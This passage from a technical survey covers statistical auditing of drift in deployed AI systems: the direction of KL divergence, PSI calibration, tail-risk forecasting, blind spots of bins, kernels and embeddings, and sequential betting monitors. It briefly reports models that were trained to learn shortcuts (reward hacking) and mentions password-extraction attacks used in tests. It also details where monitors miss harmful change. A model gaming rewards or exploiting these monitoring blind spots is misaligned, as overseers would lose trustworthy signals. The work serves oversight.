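For e = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, this is 0.151. For q = 10⁻³⁰ it is 0.635, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. A fluent answer that the old system would almost never have written can easily have a probability that small.

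Li and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a standard normal distribution as the reference and a deployed distribution that has 5% of its probability in a second peak six standard deviations away. KL(reference ‖ deployed) is 0.0505, and KL(deployed ‖ reference) is 0.704. If the second peak moves further out, the smaller value stays about the same, while the larger one grows with the square of the distance.

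If a behaviour disappears, KL is instead much larger with the reference first. In another simulation, the reference has two peaks and the deployed distribution keeps only one of them. KL is 8.31 with the reference first and 0.689 with the deployed distribution first. The small figure is close to ln 2 (about 0.693) because every answer the new system still gives has become about twice as likely. The large figure comes from the half of the old answers that the new system has almost stopped giving. An auditor who computed only the small figure could not tell from it whether the missing half consisted of insults or safety warnings.

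Ordinary drift can also hide a new behaviour. When the whole original bell curve shifts by one standard deviation, KL is 0.477 in both directions. Adding the distant 5% peak raises it to 0.528 with the reference first, an increase an auditor could easily overlook, and to 1.161 with the deployed distribution first. With the peak present, the difference between the two directions stays between 0.63 and 0.65 for shifts of up to one standard deviation, so an auditor who can compute both should also check the difference. A difference does not prove that there is a new behaviour, because the two values also differ when answers only become more or less varied.

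The same paper reports measurements of both directions on real language models. The experimenters trained copies of Qwen3 models on mathematics problems for 300 steps, rewarding one copy only for correct answers and another only for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Rewarding brevity alone can produce answers of about nine tokens, too short to contain a solution.

| Model and reward | KL per token, original first | KL per token, trained model first |
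|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.16 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.15 | 4.18 |

When the divergence is computed with the original model first, the smaller model's two copies look equally close to the original, while the larger model's brevity copy looks much closer than its correctness copy. With the trained model first, the brevity copies stand out at both sizes. On programming tasks, the copies that had learned a shortcut stand out in both directions, though less so with the original first.

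These figures are averages per token. A nine-token answer at 3.47 nats per token totals about 31 nats, while a 300-token answer at 0.29 nats per token totals 87. An auditor who compared whole answers of these lengths would rank the two copies in the opposite order.

### Which direction an auditor should choose

Ba recommends putting the deployed distribution first in routine monitoring, where the question is whether the population has moved away from what the model was trained on. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, put the reference first. They study fine-tuning, where they see forgetting as the main danger. A model trained further on one specialist field may lose general reasoning or become worse at following instructions. Putting the reference first averages over the old model's answers, so it counts these losses in full. The other direction adds little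 penalty when a model loses part of its old behaviour.

Which of these recommendations is better depends on the audit. A regulator worried about new dangerous outputs should put the deployed distribution first, while a hospital that relies on an assistant to keep mentioning drug interactions should put the reference first.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that the two directions agree to second order near the reference, where "near" means that each answer's probability has changed by only a small fraction. The choice of direction can therefore still matter for an update that leaves 99% of the answers unaffected. If such an update raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a billion to 1%, that probability has grown ten-million-fold.

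KL does not measure capability, even when the reference comes first. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on translation, one method produced a KL of 0.11 and lowered the average score on mathematics, programming and reasoning tests by 7.7 points. Another produced a KL of 0.12 and raised the average by only 0.1 points. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has kept a particular skill will learn more from a test of that skill than from KL in either direction.

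For free text, the choice of direction may depend on what the auditor kept from March. KL with the reference first needs the stored answers, their old probabilities, and the probabilities that the new model gives them. KL with the deployed distribution first needs fresh answers and the old model's probabilities for them, so someone must still be able to run the old model. Once the provider has withdrawn that model, an auditor with a file of March answers can compute only KL with the reference first, which hardly reacts to new behaviour. More stored answers do not help, because the old model almost never showed that behaviour, so the auditor has to collect and label new answers.

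### The one-in-a-million case

A system that answers billions of prompts can do serious damage through a handful of them, so an auditor may care more about the worst case than the average. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) score each input by how close it brings the system to failure, then consider the score that one input in N exceeds. They report that even when the KL divergence and Wasserstein distance between two distributions are arbitrarily small, this score can differ between them by any amount if N is large enough.

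For example, suppose that under the reference the share of inputs with a score above t is e^(−t). One input in N then scores above ln N, and for any g > 0, a share of e^(−g)/N scores above ln N + g. Suppose the inputs scoring above ln N + g all become more common in the same proportion, until their share is 1/N, and all other inputs become very slightly rarer. The one-in-N score then rises from ln N to ln N + g.

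The binary KL formula gives the cost of this change. With the deployed distribution first, KL is approximately

(g − 1 + e^(−g)) / N,

which is less than g/N. With the reference first it is lower still. The Wasserstein distance is less than (ln N + g)/N, because a share of less than 1/N moves an average distance of about ln N + g. For any fixed gap, both go to zero as N grows.

When N is one million and the gap is 5, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to 18.8. KL is about 0.000004, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.000019, and even the chi-square divergence, which is more sensitive to rare events, is only about 0.00015. Yet an input as dangerous as the new one-in-a-million case used to turn up once in 148 million inputs. For a service with ten million prompts a day, failures that severe have increased from one every two weeks to ten a day.

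No reasonable tolerance solves this problem, because a KL threshold low enough to exclude the change would be far below what an auditor can estimate from a sample of ordinary size. These divergences weight each outcome by how often it occurs, and the outcomes that matter here occur one time in a million.

An auditor can instead measure the tail directly. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this without observing any failures. The auditor takes the highest risk scores in the audit sample, such as the top ten, and plots each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, the auditor extends it to the much rarer inputs expected in deployment.

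Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. They based the risk score on the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, picked to illustrate a large error, a line through the scores of 250 prompts underestimated the worst case among 2,050 other prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

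Part of the error comes from fitting a straight line to curved tails. A more serious source of error is a rare kind of input that the audit sample does not contain, because the scores of common inputs may carry no information about it. In an experiment where users try to extract a secret password from a model, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the line was fitted only to the mildest type of attack and tested on the other types. An auditor can instead search for dangerous inputs and correct for over-sampling them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this means deliberately provoking many severe failures, which may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

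### Empty categories

If the March reference audit found no harmful answers and 0.3% of September's answers are harmful, KL divergence with the deployed distribution first includes the term 0.003 × ln(0.003/0), which is infinite. With the reference first, harmful answers contribute nothing because each category is weighted by its share of the reference answers, which here is zero. PSI adds both directions, so it is infinite if a category is empty in only one of the two distributions.

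The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite here. If a category has share q in one distribution and none in the other, its share in the midpoint distribution is q/2. The ratio of q to the midpoint share is then 2, and the category contributes ½ q ln 2, which is 0.00104 in this example. The table at the start of the section shows the drawback. Because no ratio to the midpoint can exceed 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same whether the new behaviour used to occur once in 10,000 answers or once in a billion. KL with the deployed distribution first differs by a factor of four between these two cases.

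Users of PSI have workarounds for empty categories, but each changes what the score measures. One is to merge categories until none is empty. In the running example, merging harmful answers with refusals lowers PSI only from 0.0240 to 0.0231, but every refusal could then turn into a harmful answer without changing PSI. Another workaround is to replace the zero with a small number, but much of the result then depends on which number the auditor chooses. If 0.3% of September's answers are harmful, a stand-in of one in 10,000 adds 0.010 to PSI, and a stand-in of one in a billion adds 0.045.

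Zero probabilities can also come from how a provider runs the model. If the assistant always gives its single most likely answer, each prompt has one possible answer in March and one in September. KL for that prompt is zero if the two answers are identical and infinite if they differ at all, even by a comma. An auditor can then compare only the texts themselves, or labels for them.

### What bins, kernels and embeddings throw away

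Auditors usually sort answers into bins or turn them into numbers, then compare the results instead of the complete answers. If two distributions of answers differ only in what this step discards, any divergence computed afterwards will be zero.

Suppose a hiring tool assesses two equally large groups of applicants. In March it accepts half of each group. In September it accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The overall acceptance rate is still 50%, and the groups are still equally large, so an auditor who compares the "decision" and "group" columns separately gets zero on every measure. But the gap between the groups' acceptance rates has grown from zero to 60 percentage points. The auditor misses this because separating the columns discards the link between group and decision. Total variation between March and September is 0.30 when measured over the four combinations of the two.

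In the extreme case of a single bin, PSI is always zero. Ba mentions this criticism and replies that it does not apply to categories fixed in advance. Fixing the categories does remove one defect. The bins for a continuous score usually follow the percentiles of the reference, so swapping the two distributions changes the bins and therefore the PSI, even though its formula is symmetric. But with fixed categories, PSI still misses differences within a category. If the "harmful" outputs were rude remarks in March and working malware in September, but the category shares stayed the same, PSI would still be zero.

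Kernels lose information in a similar way. Suppose a judge scores every March answer 0.5, but scores half the September answers 0 and the other half 1. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two scores, maximum mean discrepancy compares only the averages. Both averages are 0.5, so the distance is zero, even though half the September answers got the worst possible score.

A Gaussian kernel, which treats two scores as less similar the further apart they are, can in principle distinguish any two distributions. How well it does so in practice depends on its *bandwidth*, the distance over which similarity fades. In this example, the discrepancy is 0.60 with a bandwidth of 0.5 but 0.002 with a bandwidth of 10, because the kernel then treats all scores between 0 and 1 as almost identical. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't justify trusting a particular result without knowing the bandwidth.

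An *embedding* turns a text into a list of numbers. One of the simplest counts how often each word occurs. The sentences "You can take aspirin but not ibuprofen" and "You can take ibuprofen but not aspirin" contain the same words equally often, so their embeddings are identical. If an assistant switched from one to the other in all its answers, the advice would be reversed, but the distance between the old and new answers would be zero. Modern embeddings come from neural networks and account for word order, but nobody has a list of what they leave out. An auditor can check whether an embedding captures a particular property by writing pairs of answers that differ only in that property and seeing whether the embedding separates them.

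Sorting answers into coarser categories can lower total variation, KL, chi-square, Jensen-Shannon and PSI but never raise them. A large distance between the category shares is therefore good evidence that the full answers differ too. A small distance limits how much the rates of events can have changed only for events that the categories record. For example, if the shares of a judge's three labels are within 0.01 nats of the reference, that limits the change in the rate of answers labeled harmful. It doesn't limit the change in how many answers contain a wrong dose if "wrong dose" was never a label.

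A good representation of the answers keeps the audited property and discards as much else as possible, so the full text is not necessarily the right thing to compare. Suppose the March assistant never began an answer with "Sure!", the September assistant always does, and nothing that matters has changed. The two have no answer in common, so total variation is 1 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693, their highest possible values, and KL is infinite. If harmful answers then become more common, none of these measures can rise further, so the comparison cannot detect the increase.

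### Matching the measure to the audited property

If an auditor can feasibly count the outcome that matters, a count is usually better than a distance. A distance is useful when nobody has yet specified the harm, when labels are too expensive, or when the auditor wants a warning that covers many properties. Several of the rows below apply to most real audits, so a single drift score will rarely be enough.

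| Audited property | Suitable divergence or direct measurement | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of a known harm | Labelled count on current answers; total variation over the labels if the count is too expensive | Harms without a label; total variation gives no extra weight to rare events |
| Appearance of new behaviour | KL with the deployed distribution first | Dropped behaviour; infinite if the reference gives the behaviour no probability |
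| Survival of existing skills and safeguards | A test of each skill; KL with the reference first for the rest | A new behaviour in a share e of answers adds at most −ln(1 − e); equal KL can come with very different losses of skill |
| Worst case among N uses | Highest risk scores, extended to rarer inputs; deliberate search for failures | Kinds of input that neither the sample nor the search contains |
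| Gap between two groups | Separate rates for each group, or a divergence over combinations of group and outcome | Groups that the data do not record |
| Mix of categories, some of them empty | Jensen-Shannon divergence | How unlikely a new category used to be; changes inside a category |
| Severity on an ordered scale | Wasserstein distance | Rare severe cases, unless the scale places them very far away |
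| General change in free text, without access to probabilities | Maximum mean discrepancy, with a kernel tested on pairs that differ in the audited property | Anything the kernel or embedding treats as the same; rare harms |

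## What a finite sample can show about drift

An auditor who can only send prompts and count the answers doesn't know the true reference and deployed distributions. The auditor has only a sample from each, and two samples differ even when the system hasn't changed.

### The noise in a drift score

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 answers in March and another 1,000 in September, and the assistant has not changed in between. The true refusal share is 9.9% both times, but the two measured shares typically differ by about 1.3 percentage points. A divergence is positive whether the measured share rises or falls, so an estimated divergence is almost always above zero, even without drift.

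For PSI, the size of this noise follows from a short calculation. Let n be the number of reference answers, m the number of later ones and r the number of categories. Without drift, category i has the same true share pᵢ in both samples. The difference between its two measured shares, p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ, is zero on average and has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). For small differences, ln(p̂ᵢ/q̂ᵢ) is about (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)/pᵢ, so

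PSI ≈ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ.

Replacing each squared difference with its variance gives the average PSI of an unchanged system:

Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) = (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

The true shares have dropped out, and only the number of categories and the sample sizes remain.

To get false-alarm rates, the auditor needs the whole distribution of PSI, not only its average. In large samples the r differences are approximately normal. They must add up to zero, because each set of shares adds up to 1, so only r − 1 of them can vary freely. Dividing each difference by √pᵢ and by √(1/n + 1/m) gives normal variables with variance 1 in r − 1 independent directions and variance 0 in the remaining one. The sum of their squares follows the *chi-square law* with r − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the law of a sum of r − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. Since 1/n + 1/m = (n + m)/nm,

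nm/(n + m) · PSI follows approximately a chi-square law with r − 1 degrees of freedom.

Ba credits this calibration to Yurdakul and Naranjo (2021). It shows how much the usual cut-off of 0.10 depends on the sample size. The table is for ten bins.

| Observations on each side | Average PSI without drift | False alarms at a cut-off of 0.10 | Cut-off with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.338 |
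| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | Practically none | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Practically none | 0.0034 |

With 200 observations in each sample, nm/(n + m) is 100, and multiplying a PSI of 0.10 by this factor gives 10. A chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 10 about 35% of the time, so the customary cut-off of 0.10 often gives a false alarm at this sample size. With 10,000 observations in each sample, the factor is 5,000, and any PSI above 16.92/5,000, or about 0.0034, is significant at the 5% level. The customary cut-off has a false-alarm rate of 5% only when each sample contains about 340 observations.

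In large samples the customary bands have the opposite fault and can miss a real change. In an example Ba constructs, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 messages in each of two weeks, and questions about account balances rise from 25% to 33% of the total. PSI is 0.036, which counts as "little change". Multiplying PSI by 2,500 gives a test statistic of about 90, well above the 5% cut-off of 9.49 for five categories. The change is therefore real, but the test does not measure whether it matters to the bank.

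The chi-square approximation is reliable only with enough observations in every category, and a common rule is at least five expected answers in each. In the running example only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, so the auditor would need 5,000 answers in each sample. Ba's simulations with five categories show a mild error in small samples. The calibrated test raised false alarms in 5.8% of cases with 100 observations in each sample, and in 5.0% with 1,000.

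Checking many properties at once also increases false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent properties, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Checking the same property repeatedly requires different methods.

### When the reference is an estimate

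If the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly, for example because it consists of target shares written into a contract, n is effectively infinite and the factor nm/(n + m) becomes m. If the reference is instead a sample of the same size as the later one, using m doubles the test statistic. With five categories, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31%, the probability that a chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom exceeds half of 9.49. Ba's simulations gave rates between 31.6% and 33.4%. With a reference sample ten times as large as the later one, the rate would be about 7%.

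Collecting more answers in September does not remove the error in the March sample. With ten bins and 200 reference observations, the average PSI without drift stays above 0.045 and the 5% cut-off stays above 0.085, however large the September sample is. Similarly, under Ba's rule for planning sample sizes, no later sample is large enough if the reference sample is too small to detect the drift in question.

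Sampling error in a fixed reference also affects every comparison. If the March reference sample happened to contain too few refusals, every later month will seem to show an increase, and six monthly alarms in a row may all result from that one sample. A large reference sample reduces this risk, but the auditor may have to collect it before the provider withdraws the old model.

### An audit with five answers per half

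A PSI can be far above the usual cut-offs without showing any drift. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies how often auditors should repeat a question when they measure which brands language models recommend. In one dataset, three models each answered five versions of a question about Valentine's Day gifts, ten times per version, all within 36 minutes. To look for drift, Żatuchin compared the number of brands named in the first five answers with the number named in the last five, for each of the 15 combinations of model and version. The median PSI was 0.63, two and a half times the usual cut-off for taking action.

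With five answers in each half, nm/(n + m) is 2.5, so the median PSI of 0.63 becomes about 1.6. This is well below the 5% chi-square cut-off, which is 3.84 even with only two bins. The chi-square approximation is crude for such small samples, but a median of 0.63 is clearly no evidence of drift. Żatuchin also concludes that PSI is unreliable at this sample size, and now recommends at least 20 answers per half. That is still too few for the customary cut-offs, because with three bins PSI would average about 0.2 without any drift.

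The brand counts are unreliable. Two of the three models named almost no brands, and most of what the software counted in their answers was fragments, such as "ember", of longer ordinary words. The dataset is useful here only as an example of noise.

Żatuchin also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions. None of the 15 tests detected a change, but no possible set of answers could have met the threshold for one. To allow for 15 tests, Żatuchin required a probability below 0.05/15, or 0.33%. The most extreme possible result, in which every count in one half exceeds every count in the other, has a probability of 0.8% without drift, because it occurs in 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten different values into two halves. A permutation test that combined all the groups could have detected a change but did not (p = 0.26), though 36 minutes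 is a short time in which to look for drift.

### When "no change detected" is informative

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a given change. Ba recommends that auditors calculate the power for the smallest change that would matter to them, and treat a negative result as uninformative if the power is below 80%. With ten bins, 200 observations in each sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, the calibrated PSI test detects a true PSI of 0.05 only about 28% of the time, so an auditor who cares about drift of that size would learn little from a negative result.

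Żatuchin simulated audits that compare two sets of answers to one prompt. The simulated difference was large by the usual convention. A random answer from the first set ranked above one from the second set 47 percentage points more often than it ranked below. With five answers in each set, a standard rank test detected this difference only 15 to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time required between 15 and 25 answers in each set.

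In a larger dataset, five answers per question were plenty for telling which questions produce many brand names. Three models answered 250 different questions five times each, and differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of the brand counts. The other 16% came from differences among repeated answers to the same question. Five answers could still be too few to detect a change in the answers to one question.

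An auditor who keeps the questions from the original audit and repeats them needs about a sixth as many answers as one who draws new questions each time, for the same precision. This is because repeating the questions leaves only the 16% of the variance that comes from random variation between answers. The result then applies only to those questions.

The chi-square calibration treats every answer as an independent draw from one distribution, so it does not account for the advantage of repeating the same prompts. When the auditor repeats prompts, the test raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more real changes. If the data contain many answers from the same few conversations, the two samples differ by more than the formula predicts, and false alarms become more common.

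### Why small drifts are hard to see

Suppose the assistant has moved only a fraction t of the way from its March distribution P to its September distribution Q. The new distribution is P + t(Q − P), so the change in any average score is t times the full change. KL divergence shrinks faster, because for small changes it is about half the chi-square divergence, which squares the change in each share:

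KL ≈ ½ t² Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

A drift half as large therefore changes a score by half as much, but its KL divergence is only about a quarter as large.

KL determines how fast evidence of drift builds up. Even if the auditor knew both distributions exactly and only had to decide which one the answers came from, each answer would add KL(deployed ‖ reference) to the log-likelihood ratio on average. For the full September drift this is 0.0128 nats, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 234 answers on average. If the drift and its effect on users were a tenth as large, the harmful-answer rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, KL would be about 0.00015 nats, and reaching the same odds would take about 20,000 answers, 87 times as many.

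Drift while scores are being recorded can also limit how well they predict later performance. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) considers systems that partly cause their own drift, such as a recommender that influences what its users want next. Let C be the total movement of the data distribution over T steps, measured by Fisher-Rao distance, which for nearby distributions is about √(2·KL). Zaichyk proves that past performance predicts performance at the next step with an expected error of order 1/√T + C/T, and that in some cases no method can improve on this. An auditor may be unable to identify effects of size C/T from the performance record alone, and so may need data on the inputs as well as a long record of scores.

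### Testing for equality and testing a tolerance

Updates almost always change a system's outputs at least slightly, so a test with a large enough sample will reject exact equality after nearly every update. Auditors who accept some drift can test for drift beyond a tolerance, or run an equivalence test to show that drift is within it.

For small drifts, the calibrated PSI approximately follows a *noncentral* chi-square distribution, with an extra parameter equal to nm/(n + m) times the true PSI. This distribution gives the cut-offs for both tests. The table uses ten bins, a 5% error rate and, as an example, a tolerance of 0.01 for the true PSI.

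| Observations on each side | Drift proven if PSI is above | Drift beyond tolerance proven if PSI is above | Drift within tolerance proven if PSI is below | Chance of the last result for an unchanged system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.037 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0170 | 0.0073 | Nearly 100% |

With 10,000 observations on each side, a measured PSI of 0.005 shows that the system has changed and that the change is within the tolerance. A PSI of 0.10 measured with 200 observations on each side does not show either. With samples this small, the auditor has only a 7% chance of showing that drift is within the tolerance, even if the system has not changed.

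If a sample of 1,000 answers contains no harmful ones, the auditor can exclude only rates above about 0.3%, because at that rate a sample with no harmful answers still occurs 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has not doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, an auditor with a sample of 10,000 answers would need to find 12 or fewer harmful ones. If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance of this result is about 79%.

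Proving the same thing with total variation, which would have to be at most 0.001, would take far more answers. Just estimating the refusal share to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about 340,000. Total variation covers every possible change in the categories, so the auditor has to measure refusals precisely to learn about harm.

### Thousands of categories

An audit may record much finer categories than "helpful", "refusal" and "harmful", such as the topic of each answer or the sequence of tools an agent uses. Suppose the reference is known and has k equally common categories. To test for equality, the auditor can count *coincidences*, pairs of answers that fall in the same category. Among m answers there are about m²/2 pairs, and without drift each pair coincides with probability 1/k. If the total variation is ε, the probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.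 Drift therefore adds at least 2m²ε²/k coincidences, while their number varies randomly by about m/√(2k). The addition stands out once m is of the order of

√k / ε².

For 10,000 categories and ε = 0.1, the sample size is 10,000 answers. Without drift, the auditor expects about 5,000 pairs of answers in the same category, with a standard deviation of about 71. The drift that is hardest to detect by counting these pairs makes half the categories 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, which raises the expected number to 5,200. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects this drift about 87% of the time, even though the sample averages only one answer per category, too few to estimate any category's share. When the reference categories are equally common, no test can work with a sample of a smaller order, and a sample of this order is sufficient for any other fixed reference.

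A tolerance makes the problem harder because the number of coincidences does not measure total variation. If 5% of all answers move into a single category, total variation is only 0.05, but the expected number of coincidences rises to about 130,000. A threshold high enough to accept this drift would also accept the drift of 0.1 spread over all the categories. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to learn more about the individual categories.

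Let ε₁ be the tolerance and ε₂ the larger drift that the test must distinguish from it. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the sample size needed is

√k / ε₂² + (k / ln k) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

With a tolerance of zero, only the first term remains. If the tolerance is a fixed fraction of ε₂, the required sample grows almost in proportion to k instead of √k. For k = 10,000 and ε₂ = 0.1, the first term is 10,000. A tolerance of 0.01 adds about 1,100, and a tolerance of 0.05, half the drift to be detected, adds about 27,000. Because the formula leaves out constants, these figures show how the required sample grows, not how many answers to collect.

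### Certificates for total variation

A *certificate* here is an upper limit on the distance between two distributions that holds with a stated confidence. For k categories and a known reference, the true total variation is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than the measured one plus

½ √((k − 1)/m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

The first term limits the average sampling error, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. With three categories, 10,000 answers and 95% confidence, the two terms add up to 0.019. With 10,000 categories, they add up to 0.51, which makes the certificate nearly useless. Continuous outputs, such as images or sensor readings, do not fall into a finite number of categories, so a certificate for them needs further assumptions.

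Andersson and Molén (2026), in *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models*, derive a certificate for one kind of image or data generator. "Drift" has a different meaning in these models' name. During training, a vector field gives the direction in which generated samples should move to match the target data. The field is zero everywhere if the generated distribution equals the target. Developers can estimate the field only at a limited number of points, called probes, and may be tempted to conclude from small values there that the two distributions are close.

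The certificate is a calculation based on the assumption that both distributions are mixtures of the same m known components, with weights aᵢ for the target and bᵢ for the generator. A vector c represents the differences between the weights. Its entries are aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ, which are all zero when the distributions are equal. The values of the field at the probes are then Mc, where the matrix M depends on the components, the probes and how the field weights nearby samples.

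Some differences between the distributions may hardly affect the field at the chosen probes. The smallest singular value of M, written σ, measures this weakness: a vector c of length 1 produces a field of length at least σ. Dividing by σ therefore converts a small measured field into a limit on c:

length of c ≤ (measured field + sampling error + approximation error) / (σ − error in M).

If the components are probability densities, total variation is at most m/2 times the length of c. If the denominator is zero or negative, the probes cannot support any conclusion, so the method abstains.

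A calculation with invented but plausible values shows how loose the result can be. With three components, ten probes, 10,000 pairs of samples, a bandwidth parameter of 1 and a Gaussian weighting of nearby samples, Andersson and Molén's formula gives a sampling error of 0.066 at 95% confidence. If there are no other errors, even a measured field of exactly zero shows only that total variation is at most 0.20 when σ is 0.5, or at most 0.99 when σ is 0.1. Lowering the limit from 0.20 to 0.05 takes about 16 times as many samples.

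Most of the looseness in this example comes from the sampling error and its division by σ. The conversion from c to total variation can be exact when the two components do not overlap. Andersson and Molén acknowledge that estimating the mixture weights directly, or using an ordinary two-sample test designed for the known components, may give tighter results. Their method is for someone who wants to know what they can prove from measurements of the field.

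The auditor must use fresh samples and fix the probes and the formula for the sampling error before anyone looks at the samples. The hardest condition to meet is that the real distributions are exact mixtures of the chosen components. If they are not, the certificate needs a separate limit on how far they are from such mixtures, which the measured field cannot provide. An auditor who worries about a new kind of output cannot assume that the old components still describe everything the system produces.

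## Monitoring a system continuously with a controlled false-alarm rate

If an auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day on fresh answers from an unchanged system, the probability of at least one false alarm within n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% after two weeks and 79% after a month. Over a year, the auditor should expect about 18 false alarms.

Testing all the answers collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows the growth in the chance of a false alarm but does not stop it. With ten equally spaced checks, a 5% test has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and that chance approaches 100% as the checks continue. Li tested a common industrial check on the scores of an unchanged LLM judge. The check, which repeats a 5% test on a rolling window after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

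One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future checks, for example by giving the kth check a share proportional to 1/k². The thirtieth check must then use a level of 0.0034%. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that such corrections make the test much less sensitive because they don't account for the checks sharing most of their data.

### A bet that should not pay

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm rate however often the auditor looks at the data and whenever the auditor stops. One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has got worse. Suppose this null hypothesis is that at most 0.1% of the assistant's answers are harmful, as in March. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new answer in turn. If the answer is harmful, the money triples. If it is harmless, the auditor loses about 0.2%, because the money is multiplied by 0.997/0.999.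 At a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1,

and at any lower rate it is below 1. The auditor therefore cannot expect to make money while the null hypothesis holds. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*.

*Ville's inequality* lets the auditor use the bet as a test. If the money starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the money reaches 20. Stopping early cannot raise the expected final amount above 1. If the money reaches 20 with probability p, those cases contribute at least 20p to the expected amount, and the other cases cannot contribute a negative amount. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. An auditor who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false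 one, even after years of checking every answer.

If the harmful-answer rate has risen to 0.3%, the money reaches 20 after 2,300 to 3,200 answers on average. The auditor may change the size of the bet based on earlier answers, but must set it before seeing the next answer. The test for language models by Richter and colleagues also uses betting.

A long quiet period makes a later alarm slower. After 10,000 answers at the March rate, the money has typically shrunk to about 0.0001, so when harm later rises, the money must grow by a factor of more than 100,000 to trigger an alarm. The *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure* avoids this by starting a new one-unit bet at every answer and adding up the results. However, it doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least c answers. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues,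 2025) sets c to 20,000 in one comparison. For an auditor who checks 1,000 answers a day, that guarantees an average of at least 20 days before a false alarm.

### Tracking the risk itself

To ignore harmless drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas bet on the *risk*, the expected loss from the system's errors. The auditor computes an upper limit on the risk once, from the reference sample. During service, the auditor updates a lower limit on the current risk with every labelled case, and raises an alarm when

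lower limit now > upper limit for the reference + tolerance.

To find the lower limit, the auditor can bet against "the risk is at most 5%", "the risk is at most 6%" and so on, all at the same time. The lower limit is the smallest value that no bet has yet ruled out. If each of the two limits fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The only condition on the loss is that it has a known minimum and maximum.

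Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and watched for a 10% rise in errors. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, while blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them was not. When photographs were covered with three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently raised errors beyond the tolerance.

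Uncertainty about the reference makes the test less sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled reference cases, the upper limit on the reference error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor needed evidence that the error rate was at least 7.5 points above the reference estimate.

When the risk keeps changing, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, which can hide a recent rise. Suppose daily traffic is constant, the tolerance is 5 points, and the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 15%. The average passes 10% only after another 200 days, so even an auditor who saw every error would have to wait that long. Methods that look for a change at an unknown date avoid this problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay for one such method is shorter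 when the rise in risk is larger.

Risk tracking needs true labels from service, which may arrive late but must arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of labels by having a second model, such as an LLM judge, label many more cases. In its simplest form, the estimated risk is

average loss by the judge's labels on the unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − loss by the judge's labels) on the labelled cases.

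Suppose the judge finds errors in 4% of 1,500 unlabelled answers. On 100 other answers, human reviewers find errors in 9% and the judge in 5%. The estimated error rate is then 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%. A poor judge makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

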